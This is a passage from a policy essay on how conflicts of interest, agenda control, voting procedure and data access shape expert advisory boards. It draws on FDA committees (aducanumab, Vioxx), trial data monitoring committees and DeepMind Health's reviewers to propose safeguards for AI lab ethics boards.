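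At 38% of the meetings, at least one consumer representative was active in a group funded by a drug company, and at 11% the group had received money from the company whose drug was under review. The figures varied widely between committees. On the committee for nervous system drugs, 89% of meetings had a consumer representative with a tie to a group that drug companies funded.

These figures are probably underestimates, because the researchers assumed that a group had no drug-company donors if they could not find any. But they counted a group with one small donation the same as a group that depends on the industry. In an earlier survey, 12% of patient organisations said more than half of their funding came from industry. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether these ties changed anyone's vote.

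At the meeting, representatives often did not disclose their role in the group. Even when they did, the audience would have had to look up the group's donors. The FDA may not know about all of these ties either. The part of its form that covers them, "Other Involvements", takes up about 2% of the form. The instructions mention gifts of research materials, but not advocacy groups.

Kanter and Mankowitz recommend making the form clearer and publishing the appearance authorisations. The form would be easy to fix, but publishing the authorisations might first require a change to the government's ethics regulations.

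### Which disclosures help

A disclosure must be specific enough to act on. The American Psychiatric Association asked the experts who revised its diagnostic manual, the DSM, to declare their financial ties, but let them describe paid talks for drug companies simply as "honoraria". Such talks often come through a speakers' bureau, which typically gives the company the right to control what the speaker says. None of the 141 panel members declared belonging to one, according to *A Comparison of DSM-IV and DSM-5 Panel Members' Financial Associations with Industry*. An internet search found that 15% had disclosed elsewhere that they were on a company's speakers' bureau or advisory board.

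Some disclosures are so broad that they mainly protect the person making them. Cain quotes a notice in which the broker Charles Schwab warned that the firm, its staff, its consultants or their clients might hold investments in companies the firm discussed. Readers learn nothing from this about any particular recommendation, but the firm can say that it warned everyone.

Someone also needs to check the disclosures. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* reports that in ten studies with data on undisclosed conflicts, 32% of the people who wrote clinical guidelines had received industry payments they had not declared. Rand and colleagues suggest comparing clinicians' statements with Open Payments, the federal database of company payments to doctors, and checking advocacy groups through their tax filings. These records have gaps. For example, companies with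 no products on the US market do not have to report payments, and some of them bring new drugs to the FDA.

Even an accurate disclosure may do little good if the adviser then votes as usual, because readers must correct for the bias themselves, which the participants in the coin experiment did badly. Requiring members with certain ties to stand aside avoids this problem and gives experts who want a seat a stronger reason to refuse those ties. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, similarly concludes that effective disclosure depends critically on how it changes advisers' behaviour, and recommends involving an outside party.

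An AI lab already knows what it pays its own board members, so disclosing those payments achieves something only if the lab publishes them. It could do so more completely than the FDA can because it has the records. A list of each member's fees, grants and shares would let outsiders judge how much that member stands to lose by criticising the lab. But if the lab also decides which members must recuse themselves, it could be as selective about conflicts as the EPA was with its grant rule. An outside ethics officer who applied published rules would make such selectivity harder.

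## Who sets the questions and the timing

A panel of well-chosen experts with no financial ties can still give the answer its convener wants if the convener picks the question. Agenda control is the power to decide whether and when a board meets, which questions it considers and how they are worded. It usually includes deciding who addresses the members and what voting procedure they use. Each of these choices can change the result even if the members stay the same.

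| The convener's choice | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Whether to meet | A board that never meets cannot object |
| When to meet | Early advice may miss the main results, and late advice may come after the company has committed to a launch |
| Which question to ask | Members who oppose a product may honestly answer yes to a narrower question |
| How to word it | A preamble can treat disputed points as settled |
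| Who presents | Members may hear only one side of an internal dispute |
| How members vote | Members who vote in turn can follow the first few |

The choice of question can change what a board appears to conclude. Suppose nine advisers review a drug. Three think it is effective and safe, three think it is effective but unsafe, and three think it is safe but ineffective. If the convener asks whether the drug works, they vote 6–3 yes, and they do the same if it asks whether the drug is safe. But if it asks whether the drug should go on sale, they vote 6–3 no, because only three think it is both effective and safe. A convener that asked only the first two questions could truthfully announce that its advisers had found the drug effective and safe.

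### The questions about aducanumab

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen tested it in two large trials of identical design, Study 301 and Study 302, and stopped both in March 2019 after an independent committee monitoring the data concluded they were unlikely to succeed. A later analysis suggested the drug had worked in Study 302 but not in Study 301.

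The FDA and Biogen examined the results together. In *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), staff of the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the agency and the company over the following year.

On November 6, 2020, the FDA asked its advisory committee on nervous system drugs four questions. The 11 voting members could answer yes, no or "uncertain", a new option. The table condenses the wording in the FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020) and gives the votes reported in Oakes's *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* (2020).

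| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Study 302, viewed without regard for Study 301, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does Study 103, an early-stage trial, provide supportive evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Has Biogen presented strong evidence that the drug affects the underlying disease process? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| In light of all this, is it reasonable to treat Study 302 as the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

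In the first question, members were asked to ignore a failed trial. Michael Gold, the panel's non-voting industry representative, said he had "real serious issues" with separating two studies of the same design. His objection has a statistical basis. If a drug does nothing and each trial has a 2.5% chance of wrongly favouring it, both trials will favour it about once in 1,600 cases, but at least one will do so about once in 20. The successful trial is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems when it is singled out after the results are known.

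The last question was 53 words long in the FDA's draft. The first 33 words listed findings that might support a yes vote, including the results of Study 103 and "evidence of a pharmacodynamic effect", meaning an effect on the disease process. No member had found Study 103 supportive, and six had just said they were uncertain about the effect. Under the FDA's own guidance, a question for a vote should have few qualifiers and should not be leading.

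The panel did not say yes, despite the wording of the question. Several members criticised the wording, and Scott Emerson, a biostatistician at the University of Washington, called the proceedings "terrifically one-sided". So experts can resist a loaded question if they notice it. These members had the statistical training to do so, and they were speaking in public about a dispute that was easy to see. A board that meets privately and relies on its convener to explain the data would find it harder to resist.

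### The joint briefing document

Emerson also objected to the choice of speakers. The FDA's statistician, Tristan Massie, saw "no compelling, substantial evidence" that the drug worked and wanted another trial. But Emerson said that Massie had no chance to give his own presentation, and that the FDA's presentation reached much the same conclusions as Biogen's.

The FDA and the drug company normally write separate briefing papers for an advisory panel. For aducanumab, the FDA and Biogen wrote one together, which the agency had done only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. The agency had used joint papers when there was broad agreement about a drug, but its neurologists and statisticians disagreed about this one. The statisticians had joined the early discussions with Biogen, but their colleagues stopped inviting them in about October 2019, after they raised concerns. A year later,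 the statisticians received a draft of the briefing paper two or three days before their comments were due.

Biogen saw the FDA's responses to its arguments before the panel did. In October 2020, FDA staff also asked Biogen to take a paragraph that the agency had written and move it into the company's part of the document prepared for the panel. A panel member who saw that the company's and the agency's parts agreed might have taken them for independent judgements, although the same people had worked on both.

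The FDA finished an internal review eight days before it approved the drug. The review concluded that a joint document was "not an appropriate approach in this instance". It found that the document had not given equal weight to the neurologists' and statisticians' views and appeared more favourable to approval. It recommended using joint documents only when the agency's staff agree on the data.

### Approval on a different basis

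On June 7, 2021, the FDA approved aducanumab through its accelerated approval pathway. This pathway lets the agency approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. The FDA decided that aducanumab reduced amyloid plaque and that this reduction was reasonably likely to slow patients' decline.

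The panel had not considered this argument. At the November meeting, Billy Dunn, who led the FDA's neuroscience office, said that the agency was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy". According to the House committees' staff, the FDA seriously considered accelerated approval only after April 7, 2021, when an internal council gave unfavourable feedback on ordinary approval. The agency told Biogen about the change on April 28, 40 days before the approval, but did not reconvene the panel.

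The FDA could point out that no panel member had voted no on whether aducanumab affects the disease process. But that question did not cover the disputed step, whether removing plaque helps patients. In its own 2018 guidance, the agency had said there was no sufficiently reliable evidence that such an effect would predict a benefit.

Three committee members resigned in protest. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history".

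The FDA defended its decision the day it announced it. In a letter to the panel's chair, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease*, Dunn (2021) wrote that the agency had listened carefully to the panel's concerns about the conflicting trials, and that those concerns had led it to reconsider accelerated approval, which suits drugs whose benefit is still uncertain. He said the panel had not directly discussed this option because its meeting had focused on evidence of clinical benefit. The FDA later told the House committees that it had also relied on data from two similar drugs, some of which were not available in November. When the congressional report came out, the agency said that frequent contact with companies was part of its job, according to Fortune (2022).

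Some of this defence is persuasive. The law did not require the FDA to ask the panel again, close work with a company can bring a useful drug to patients sooner, and new data can be a good reason to reconsider. But the new data were an equally good reason to reconvene the panel, and the November meeting focused on clinical benefit because the FDA had written the questions that way. The agency must give 15 days' notice of a meeting and had more than twice that long, although preparing a meeting takes longer than the notice period and might have delayed the decision.

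The congressional investigators concluded that the FDA had departed from its own guidance, kept an incomplete record of its contacts with Biogen and collaborated inappropriately on the briefing document. They recommended a protocol for joint documents. The FDA had already drawn up plans in July 2021 to act on its internal review, but it was still carrying out that review's recommendations in August 2022.

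### Voting in turn or all at once

Until 2007, members of FDA panels usually voted aloud, one after another. When the chairman of a 1999 meeting about Vioxx asked a Dr Katona to begin, Katona replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

If seven colleagues have already said yes, the last voter may reasonably suspect that they know something she does not, and vote yes despite her doubts. The convener then counts eight opinions in favour, but the eighth adds little new information.

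*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) analysed 10,466 votes from 1996 to 2014 to estimate how often this happened. Members who voted simultaneously could not see each other's choices, so the researchers used those votes to help estimate how members vote on their own judgement. They then looked for signs of influence in the order of the earlier, sequential votes. Their model suggests that about half of members took previous votes into account and that about 9% of sequential votes, or roughly one on a panel of 12, were "herd votes", meaning the member would otherwise have voted the other way.

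Temporary members were more likely than regular ones to take earlier votes into account (an estimated 55% versus 38%). The FDA can add temporary members for a particular meeting, so a convener that wanted a lopsided result from a sequential vote could, in principle, seat a few confident supporters first and several temporary members after them.

The move to simultaneous voting may have improved the discussion too. In *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou studied 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016. The share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26% after the change. After adjusting for differences between the meetings, they estimated a smaller fall, from 44.5% to 32.1%.

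More than half of the adjusted fall was associated with broader discussion, measured by how widely the words in each transcript varied in meaning. Members also directed more of their questions to one another and shared speaking time more equally. A member who has to vote without hearing her colleagues' votes has more reason to ask what they think beforehand.

The panels' recommendations may also have become more accurate. Companies or the FDA later withdrew 6 of the 70 drugs that both the panel and the agency had backed before the change, and 5 of the 145 that both had backed after it. Of these drugs, some were approved without a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent safety warning. Among them, 14 of 43 from before the change later received one, compared with 6 of 68 from after it.

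This evidence is limited because every committee changed its procedure at the same time, leaving none for comparison. The limit on conflict-of-interest waivers also dates from 2007. Cooper and Golec blame that limit for a loss of expertise, while Chan and Markou attribute changes after 2007 to the new procedure. Chan and Markou did adjust for conflicts of interest, and their findings on discussion and unanimity held up when they looked only at the three years on either side of the change. When they also allowed for newer drugs having had less time for problems to emerge, the fall in new warnings remained significant, but the fall in withdrawals did not.

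Simultaneous voting does not remove the influence of speaking order. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, an analysis of non-unanimous votes by the FDA's panel on heart devices, found that members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority under both voting methods. This does not fit simple herding, in which late voters would tend to join the majority. Perhaps the first speakers persuade most of the others before anyone with doubts has spoken. Newham and Midjord note that the chair and the committee's executive secretary jointly decided the seating plan, which set the voting order. Drawing seats by lot would be an easy improvement.

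### Whether to hold a vote

After the aducanumab approval, Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, suggested that advisory panels did not need to vote at every meeting. Peter Stein, who ran the agency's office for new drugs, described voting as largely a way to learn what members think, according to Pink Sheet's *Adcomm Reform*. He said review divisions could choose a discussion without a vote if that gave them the advice they needed.

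FDA advisory committee members strongly support voting. When the Federation of American Scientists interviewed members in 2024, most gave voting the top score for importance. The federation recommended that the FDA keep voting, define when it should happen and end any remaining sequential votes. In a separate survey of more than 400 members by the consultancy 3D Communications, 95% wanted to keep votes on the benefits and risks of medical products.

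The members have a good argument for voting, although they have an interest in keeping a power that gets them attention, and 30 interviews are a small sample. A discussion can convey doubts that a yes-or-no vote leaves out, but it also lets the convener choose which comments to emphasise. After a panel voted 10–0 against aducanumab, with one member uncertain, the FDA could not easily have described the panel as divided.

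### When the convener need not ask

The FDA can avoid an awkward vote by not holding a meeting. According to the federation, the agency referred 55% of the drugs it approved in 2010 to an advisory committee, but only 6% of those it approved in 2021. Throughout this period, the agency had to give reasons when it did not consult a committee about a new active ingredient, but this requirement did not prevent the decline. Some of the meetings it did not hold may have been unnecessary, but nobody can tell how many without knowing what the panels would have said.

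Companies have the same freedom, as Axon showed when it announced a plan for Taser-carrying drones in schools without consulting its ethics board.

In September 2025, the head of the FDA's drug centre, George Tidmarsh, said the agency "would like to get away" from panels that vote on individual drugs. He called the meetings redundant and "a tremendous amount of work" and wanted to spend the time on broader questions, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. Critics said the change would shield the agency's decisions from public scrutiny.

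An episode in March 2026 supports the critics. At a private press conference held by the Trump administration, a senior FDA official anonymously criticised UniQure's experimental treatment for Huntington's disease. Lawrence (2026) points out in *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* that the agency often used to take such disputes to public meetings. There, the company could have answered the criticism in front of independent experts, and patients could have spoken.

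The FDA still consulted outsiders in this period, but increasingly through "expert panels" that its leaders picked for the occasion. In July 2025, for example, it held panels on hormone therapy for menopause and on antidepressants in pregnancy. Kesselheim and Joseph Daval argue that these panels may violate the Federal Advisory Committee Act (Craven, 2026, *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements*).

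The agency may have a legal defence, because federal rules exempt groups that give officials individual advice instead of a collective recommendation. But the exemption creates a large loophole. An official who wants public support for a policy could invite ten experts who already favour it, ask each for an individual opinion and never hold a vote.

The regular committees returned gradually. On April 30, 2026, the FDA convened outside advisers for the first time since July 2025, to consider two cancer drug applications from AstraZeneca. BioSpace's *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'* reports that some analysts were encouraged, while others were waiting for deeper changes. Commissioner Marty Makary resigned in May. BioCentury reported that his acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, decided to use the committees routinely again and to ask them about controversial decisions from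 Makary's time. In September, the FDA called the committees a "cornerstone" of its regulatory process.

More meetings do not necessarily give advisers more influence. Capricor's chief executive, Linda Marbán, told BioSpace that she was "surprised" when the FDA scheduled a meeting on the company's treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. She wondered whether the agency had scheduled it because Diamantas wanted more meetings. The panel on the melanoma drug RP1 met in the second half of July, and the FDA's target date for a decision was August 2, so the agency had about two weeks at most to act on the panel's advice.

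Diamantas left too when his resignation took effect on December 4, 2026, and Sara Brenner became acting commissioner, according to *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026). She could return to Tidmarsh's approach for most new drugs, as long as the agency gives its reasons where the law requires them.

### Limiting the convener's control

A fixed trigger is an event, named in the charter, after which the convener must consult the board. This takes the decision to consult away from whoever holds office. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2024) recommends more consistent referrals to FDA committees, more time for discussion, and stronger voting procedures.

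A trigger for consulting the board works best if outsiders can tell when it has occurred. A rule that covers every drug with a new active ingredient meets this test, but one that covers "significant" safety concerns lets the convener decide what is significant. The charter also needs to set a minimum time between the advice and the decision, or the convener could consult the board one day and launch the next.

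The aducanumab case suggests two further triggers. The first is disagreement among the convener's own reviewers, in which case each side should present its view to the board. The second is a change in the basis for a decision after the board has given its advice. The second trigger would have sent the question of accelerated approval back to the panel in April 2021.

Tidmarsh was right that meetings take a lot of work, and triggers add more of them. A board that has to review every minor update will have less time for important decisions, and its members may start to treat the reviews as a formality. The board could handle routine cases by written consultation and meet only for contested ones.

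Members also need the right to add agenda items, because no list of triggers will cover everything. The FDA makes a chair check with officials before adding a vote, and it has a legitimate reason. It screens members for conflicts of interest on the announced topic, and a new question might involve a different company. If any three members could add a question at least two weeks before a meeting, the convener would have time to repeat the screening. Requiring a majority instead would let members who agree with the convener block the question.

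If the aducanumab panel had been able to add its own questions, it could have voted on whether the FDA should approve the drug, which none of the four questions directly addressed. It would probably not have voted on accelerated approval, because Dunn had told members that the agency was not relying on amyloid as a basis for it. To take up that option after the FDA changed its mind, members would also have needed the right to call a meeting themselves.

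Publishing questions in advance is the easiest remedy, and the FDA's guidance already recommends including them in the briefing papers where possible. Advance publication does little good if the papers appear only two business days before the meeting. Members need enough time to propose different wording, and the convener should have to explain publicly why it rejected a proposal.

Ideally, the convener would publish the main questions before anyone knows the results. If the FDA had written its question before the trials ended, it could not have asked the panel to set aside Study 301, because nobody yet knew which of the two trials would fail.

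## What the board is allowed to see

Well-worded questions do little to help advisers who cannot check the evidence. If members see only the convener's summary, they can reason carefully and honestly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

Merck designed, paid for and ran a trial of its painkiller Vioxx before asking Jeffrey Lisse to help with the article about it. The published article, with Lisse as first author, left out some participants' deaths. When a reporter asked him about one of the deaths, he replied, "Basically, I went with the cardiovascular data that was presented to me", according to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*.

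A summary can also mislead when every number in it is correct. Merck tested Vioxx against Alzheimer's disease in two other trials. The published articles gave figures for deaths without a statistical test and concluded that the drug was "well tolerated". In April 2001, Merck's internal analysis of the two trials combined showed a significant increase in deaths. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, the company neither disclosed this to the FDA nor published it promptly.

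A board with the raw data could have run the missing test itself. Most boards would need their own analyst to do this, and enough time to act on the answer before the decision. They also need the right to question employees, who know which tests the company repeated, which it dropped and which results surprised people.

Company directors have a similar problem, because many work part-time and rely on what managers tell them. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an AI company's ethics board could interview staff in risk-related jobs, commission outside audits and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. An employee who knows that a summary is wrong could then take the evidence to the board, if she trusts it to protect her.

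### How data monitoring committees work

Drug trials have the best-developed model of access. A data monitoring committee is a small group of experts who see a trial's results while it is still running and can recommend that the sponsor stop it. The sponsor usually appoints and pays the members, so the committee is much like a company's own advisory board.

Advisers to the US National Institutes of Health proposed data monitoring committees for clinical trials in 1967, because people closely involved in a trial could not be expected to judge its early results objectively. The FDA requires a committee only for certain emergency research done without patients' consent, but strongly recommends one whenever participants are at risk of death or serious illness.

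The FDA's latest guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), is a draft that will replace a 2006 version once final. It recommends that committee members have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, apart from their pay for serving. People known to have strong views on the treatment are usually unsuitable too.

Each committee should have a charter before anyone analyses interim results, and ideally before the first participant enrols. The charter sets out the questions the committee will address, the data it will see, its meeting schedule and the recommendations it can make. It should also cover how the sponsor can remove members or disband the committee, and how the FDA will learn the reasons. The sponsor may draft the charter, but the members have to agree to it.

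An independent statistician who is not a member of the committee prepares the confidential reports. Ideally, this statistician works outside the sponsor and has no say in changes to the trial. The committee also has its own statistician, who votes and can ask for further analyses, so the members do not depend on the company to decide which comparisons to run.

In the open session of a board meeting, the sponsor's representatives can discuss matters such as recruitment, dropouts and late data. They then leave, and in the closed session the members and the independent statistician compare the results of the treatment and control groups. The two sessions have separate minutes.

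The sponsor does not see how the drug compares with the placebo until the trial ends, unless the committee recommends a change and has to explain why. A company that knew halfway through that its drug was doing worse than the placebo might switch the main measure to one on which the drug was doing better. Doctors who heard that the drug was doing better might stop enrolling patients, because some would get the placebo instead.

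Hiding the results from the sponsor also protects the committee, because the company cannot replace members over an unwelcome trend it does not know about. But Cytel's *Regulatory Guidance on Patient-Centric DMC Risk-Benefit Assessments* warns that committees often receive data on a drug's benefits only when they ask for it, and asking reveals to the sponsor that they are worried about safety. Cytel sells statistical services for trials and gives no figure for "often", but the problem is plausible and easy to solve by sending the committee both benefit and safety data every time.

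The sponsor still decides whether to stop the trial, but the FDA may find out if it ignores a warning. The FDA recommends that sponsors report every safety-related recommendation, and it can request the committee's records after the trial.

An AI lab could fairly easily copy the charter, the closed sessions and the independent analyst. Hiding the results from the lab would be harder, because its own staff usually run the safety tests on a new model and see the results first. The advisory board would therefore start out knowing less than the lab, whereas a data monitoring committee knows more than the drug company.

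### Agreeing in advance when to stop

A committee looks at the results several times, and each look is another chance to mistake luck for a real effect. Suppose a company tests a drug meant to prevent heart attacks. Half the participants take it and half take a placebo. The trial ends after 100 heart attacks. If the drug does nothing, each heart attack is equally likely to happen in either group, but a committee that applied the usual 5% significance test after 25, 50, 75 and 100 heart attacks would find a false difference about 13% of the time.

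A stopping boundary is a threshold, set before the trial begins, that limits this risk. In this example, the committee could recommend stopping for benefit if the drug group has at least 21 fewer heart attacks than the placebo group, and for harm if it has at least 15 more. The table shows the results that would just cross each boundary.

| Heart attacks so far | Benefit (drug–placebo) | Harm (drug–placebo) |
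|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2–23 | 20–5 |
| 50 | 14–36 | 33–17 |
| 75 | 27–48 | 45–30 |
| 100 (end of trial) | 39–61 | 58–42 |

Requiring the same lead throughout makes the test very strict at first, when luck can produce large percentage differences, and easier to pass later. If the drug does nothing, the committee will wrongly find a benefit in about 2% of trials and wrongly find harm in about 9%.

The FDA says it is usually appropriate to demand less proof of harm than of benefit before stopping a trial. Board members still have to use their judgement. A drug that causes some heart attacks might prevent more deaths from something else, so the agency wants them to see data on benefits as well as safety.

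Stopping a trial too readily also has drawbacks. A trial of anti-inflammatory drugs for preventing Alzheimer's disease ended early in unusual circumstances, and Nissen (2006) argued in *ADAPT* that this left data nobody could reliably interpret. If everyone accepts a stopping boundary in advance, a decision to stop is easier to defend, and it is harder for a sponsor to argue for a stricter threshold after seeing the results.

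### The Vioxx committee

Merck's VIGOR trial compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller. The results, published in 2000, seemed to support Vioxx. *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest and the Decision to Continue the VIGOR* (2006), a blog post summarising a National Public Radio (NPR) investigation, describes what the trial's five-member monitoring committee had seen before publication.

During the trial, the committee's data showed a widening gap in adverse events between patients on Vioxx and those on naproxen. At its last meeting, in December 1999, the committee decided the heart problems were not serious enough to stop the study. Three outside experts told NPR that, in retrospect, the committee should have ended it early.

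The committee told NPR that it could not determine whether Vioxx was causing harm, naproxen was protecting the heart, or both. The trial had no placebo group, which made the question hard to answer. But Curt Furberg of Wake Forest University pointed out that there was no good evidence that naproxen protected the heart. The uncertainty also mattered less to the participants than to scientists, because patients on Vioxx were having more heart problems than they probably would have had on naproxen, whatever the cause. The best argument for continuing the trial was that Vioxx might be preventing other harms, such as bleeding ulcers.

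The committee asked Merck to analyse the heart problems as soon as possible, but Merck wanted to wait. When the chair, the rheumatologist Michael Weinblatt, insisted, Merck proposed counting only the problems reported to it by a date one month before the study ended, and he agreed. The researcher Thomas Schnitzer told Pharm Exec's *Thought Leader Scientific Expression* that the committee itself set the date. In either case, the date was chosen after members had seen interim results, which a rule agreed before the trial would have prevented.

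Because of the cut-off, Merck left three of the 20 heart attacks among Vioxx patients out of the published article. The naproxen group, which was about the same size, had four heart attacks. The omission reduced the apparent risk from five times naproxen's to 4.25 times, which was still alarming.

Weinblatt and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck stock when he became chair. Soon after he agreed to the cut-off, he signed a $60,000 contract to sit on a Merck advisory board for 12 days over two years. Some patients in the trial were still taking their drugs. Weinblatt said that the committee had completed its task by then and that he had always exercised independent medical judgement.

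Another member, David Bjorkman, told NPR that he had not spoken for Merck while on the committee. After NPR obtained company documents, he checked his records and found that he had given talks for Merck's speakers bureau in the summer of 1999.

A Merck employee attended every meeting, including the private deliberations, and wrote the minutes. Merck's lawyer said her presence did not stifle discussion. Even if that is true, Merck had an employee in the room who could hear which members were worried and how strongly. The FDA's 2024 draft guidance would exclude her from closed sessions and advise against appointing a chair who owns Merck shares, but it is not binding.

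None of this proves that money or the employee changed the decision. Independent members might have found the naproxen explanation just as hard to rule out. But the committee's failure shows that access to the right data is not enough, because its members had the comparison that outsiders lacked and still let the trial continue.

In 2004, another committee gave Merck a clearer warning. It was monitoring a trial of whether Vioxx prevented colon polyps, and it recommended stopping the trial after seeing more heart and circulatory problems among patients on the drug. Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, told CNN (2004) that the company heard of the recommendation on September 23 and withdrew Vioxx in less than a week. The trial compared Vioxx with a placebo, so naproxen could not explain the difference. That design may have contributed as much to the better outcome as the committee did.

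### DeepMind Health's reviewers

DeepMind Health was the medical division of DeepMind, an AI company that Google bought in 2014. Its main product was Streams, an app that alerted hospital staff to signs of acute kidney injury (sudden kidney damage). In late 2015, the Royal Free hospital trust in London sent DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients so that it could test the app.

When DeepMind Health launched in February 2016, it announced a panel of nine Independent Reviewers. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman chose them himself, and they elected Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, as chair. In *Independent Reviewers* (2017), DeepMind Health said they could ask any questions and explore any areas.

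The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) had unusually generous terms. It had its own secretariat, set its own agenda and could hire any expert without the company's approval. Members signed no non-disclosure agreement and could speak freely to the press. The panel's only obligation was to publish an annual report. Suleyman admitted that the company's lawyers "took a little more convincing" about the lack of secrecy rules.

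The reviewers were unpaid at first, and DeepMind gave them a budget of £50,000 a year. They spent £59,315 in the first year, and the company covered the difference. The money paid for the secretariat and for several outside reviews:

- The law firm Mills & Reeve examined the data-sharing agreements with the Royal Free, including unredacted documents. It concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a data processor on the hospital's behalf and found no evidence that it had breached confidence.
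- First Base Technologies tested the security of the app and the data centre. It found 11 vulnerabilities, ten of low severity and one of medium severity.
- Medical specialists, whom the panel found with help from the royal colleges, assessed the clinical value of Streams and two research projects.
- The consultancy Hu-Tech studied how staff would use Streams and found, among other things, that they could not operate the screen in surgical gloves.

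The panel published most of these reviews with its report, but only summarised the legal opinion. It criticised the original agreement with the Royal Free as unclear, and said the company had not fully understood the problems it was trying to solve and had done too little to address public fears that Google would get patients' data.

Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society told the Science Media Centre that other companies handling sensitive data should follow DeepMind's example. But the panel had not used all its access. At the report's launch, a journalist asked how DeepMind's plans for the Royal Free data had changed over time. Eileen Burbidge, one of the reviewers, said the panel had not discussed this with the company, according to Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data*.

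This gap mattered because the Royal Free data was the most controversial part of DeepMind Health's work. The panel also had no remit to examine the hospital trust, so it could investigate only one side of the agreement. The day before the report came out, the UK's data protection regulator ruled that the trust had broken the law by supplying the records for testing. The panel later noted that the regulator agreed with its lawyers about DeepMind's role as a processor.

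The reviewers had permission to look almost anywhere but not enough time to do so. Huppert told Quartz that the unpaid workload was unsustainable for some of them. DeepMind then agreed to pay each reviewer £6,157 a year, the same amount a non-executive director in the National Health Service receives.

The new terms gave DeepMind slightly more control. Reviewers had to give the company at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report, so that it could respond. The terms also gave DeepMind's head of applied AI the final say on new appointments.

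Despite these changes, the panel still criticised the company. In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) urged DeepMind Health to explain publicly how it intended to make money, and warned that hospitals could become dependent on its systems. It also questioned a promise on the company's website that patient data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services". One research project was already due to use Google's cloud, which some readers could reasonably see as breaking that promise.

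The panel was less demanding about security. In 2017, it endorsed First Base's recommendation to keep testing regularly. A year later, it wrote that DeepMind Health had dealt with the vulnerabilities and that another audit was unnecessary. Yet the company's reply listed several of the fixes as "planned". The flaws were minor, but a new test would have been better evidence than the company's account of its progress.

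The panel's most prescient question was whether Alphabet, Google's parent company, could order DeepMind Health to abandon its commitments. The panel recommended finding ways to make those commitments last through a change of leadership or a decision by the owners. In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018), the company praised the panel's "robust challenges".

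In November 2018, five months after that report, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google's new health division. The panel then ended. DeepMind explained that the panel had been set up for a British unit, while Streams would now be part of a global effort. Although the move may have made commercial sense, DeepMind could have kept the panel running at least until the transfer was complete. The reviewers could comment freely on the reorganisation, but their agreement gave them no power to keep the panel going during it.

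### Which secrets justify restricted access

DeepMind Health's reviewers showed that a company can give outsiders sensitive documents without binding them to secrecy. The reviewers still chose not to comment in detail on the transfer of patient records while regulators were investigating it.

Other companies will want firmer guarantees against leaks, sometimes with good reason. OpenAI, for example, gives some outside evaluators access to models before release, and a leak could help rivals or attackers. The right restriction depends on how much harm a leak could do.

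| Information | Harm from releasing it | How the board can still use it |
|---|---|---|
| Interim trial results | Doctors and participants may change their behaviour | Members study them in closed session and publish their reasons after the trial |
| Patient records | Loss of privacy | An independent analyst works with the records and gives members totals |
| Unrepaired security flaws | Attackers may exploit them | Members see them at once, and the public sees them after repair or a fixed deadline |
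| Instructions for misusing a product | Someone may follow them | A few cleared members read them and tell the others how serious the danger is |
| Trade secrets | Competitors may copy them | Members agree to protect specific documents |
| Embarrassing test results | Damage to the company's reputation | The board publishes them |

Protecting a company's reputation does not justify secrecy, but a document may contain both an embarrassing result and a trade secret. If the company redacts the document, someone outside the company needs to check what it removed. DeepMind published its hospital contracts with some passages redacted. The reviewers read the full versions and asked their lawyers whether the redactions were appropriate, so the public could benefit from this check without seeing every commercial term.

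Cleared members, who pass a background check and accept stricter rules, can read material that is too dangerous to share with the whole board. Suppose a lab finds that its new model can help a novice make a biological weapon. The full board needs to know how much help the model gives and how reliable the tests were, but not the instructions for making the weapon. Two cleared biologists could read the transcripts, question the staff who ran the tests, and report their conclusions to the rest of the board.

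When only some board members are cleared to see restricted material, the others depend on them, and the cleared members could be mistaken or too close to the company. If the company can choose whom to clear, it also gains a new way to influence the board. The board should therefore pick the candidates, and an outside body should vet them. Clearing at least two people with different backgrounds would let them challenge each other's reading of the evidence.

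A published summary can give the public the board's conclusions without revealing the secrets behind them. It is much more credible if the members write it, because a summary written by the company would show the public only what the company had prepared, the same problem a board has when it relies on its convener for information. The company may need to read a draft to catch genuine secrets. The notice period in DeepMind's 2018 terms is a reasonable precedent, since it gave the company time to respond but no right to block publication.

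Keeping a board's deliberations secret for years also makes its mistakes hard to find. The VIGOR committee last met in December 1999, but NPR did not report on its deliberations until June 2006, almost two years after Merck withdrew the drug. A fixed date for releasing minutes and data, with patients' identities removed, would have let other scientists examine the committee's decision much sooner.

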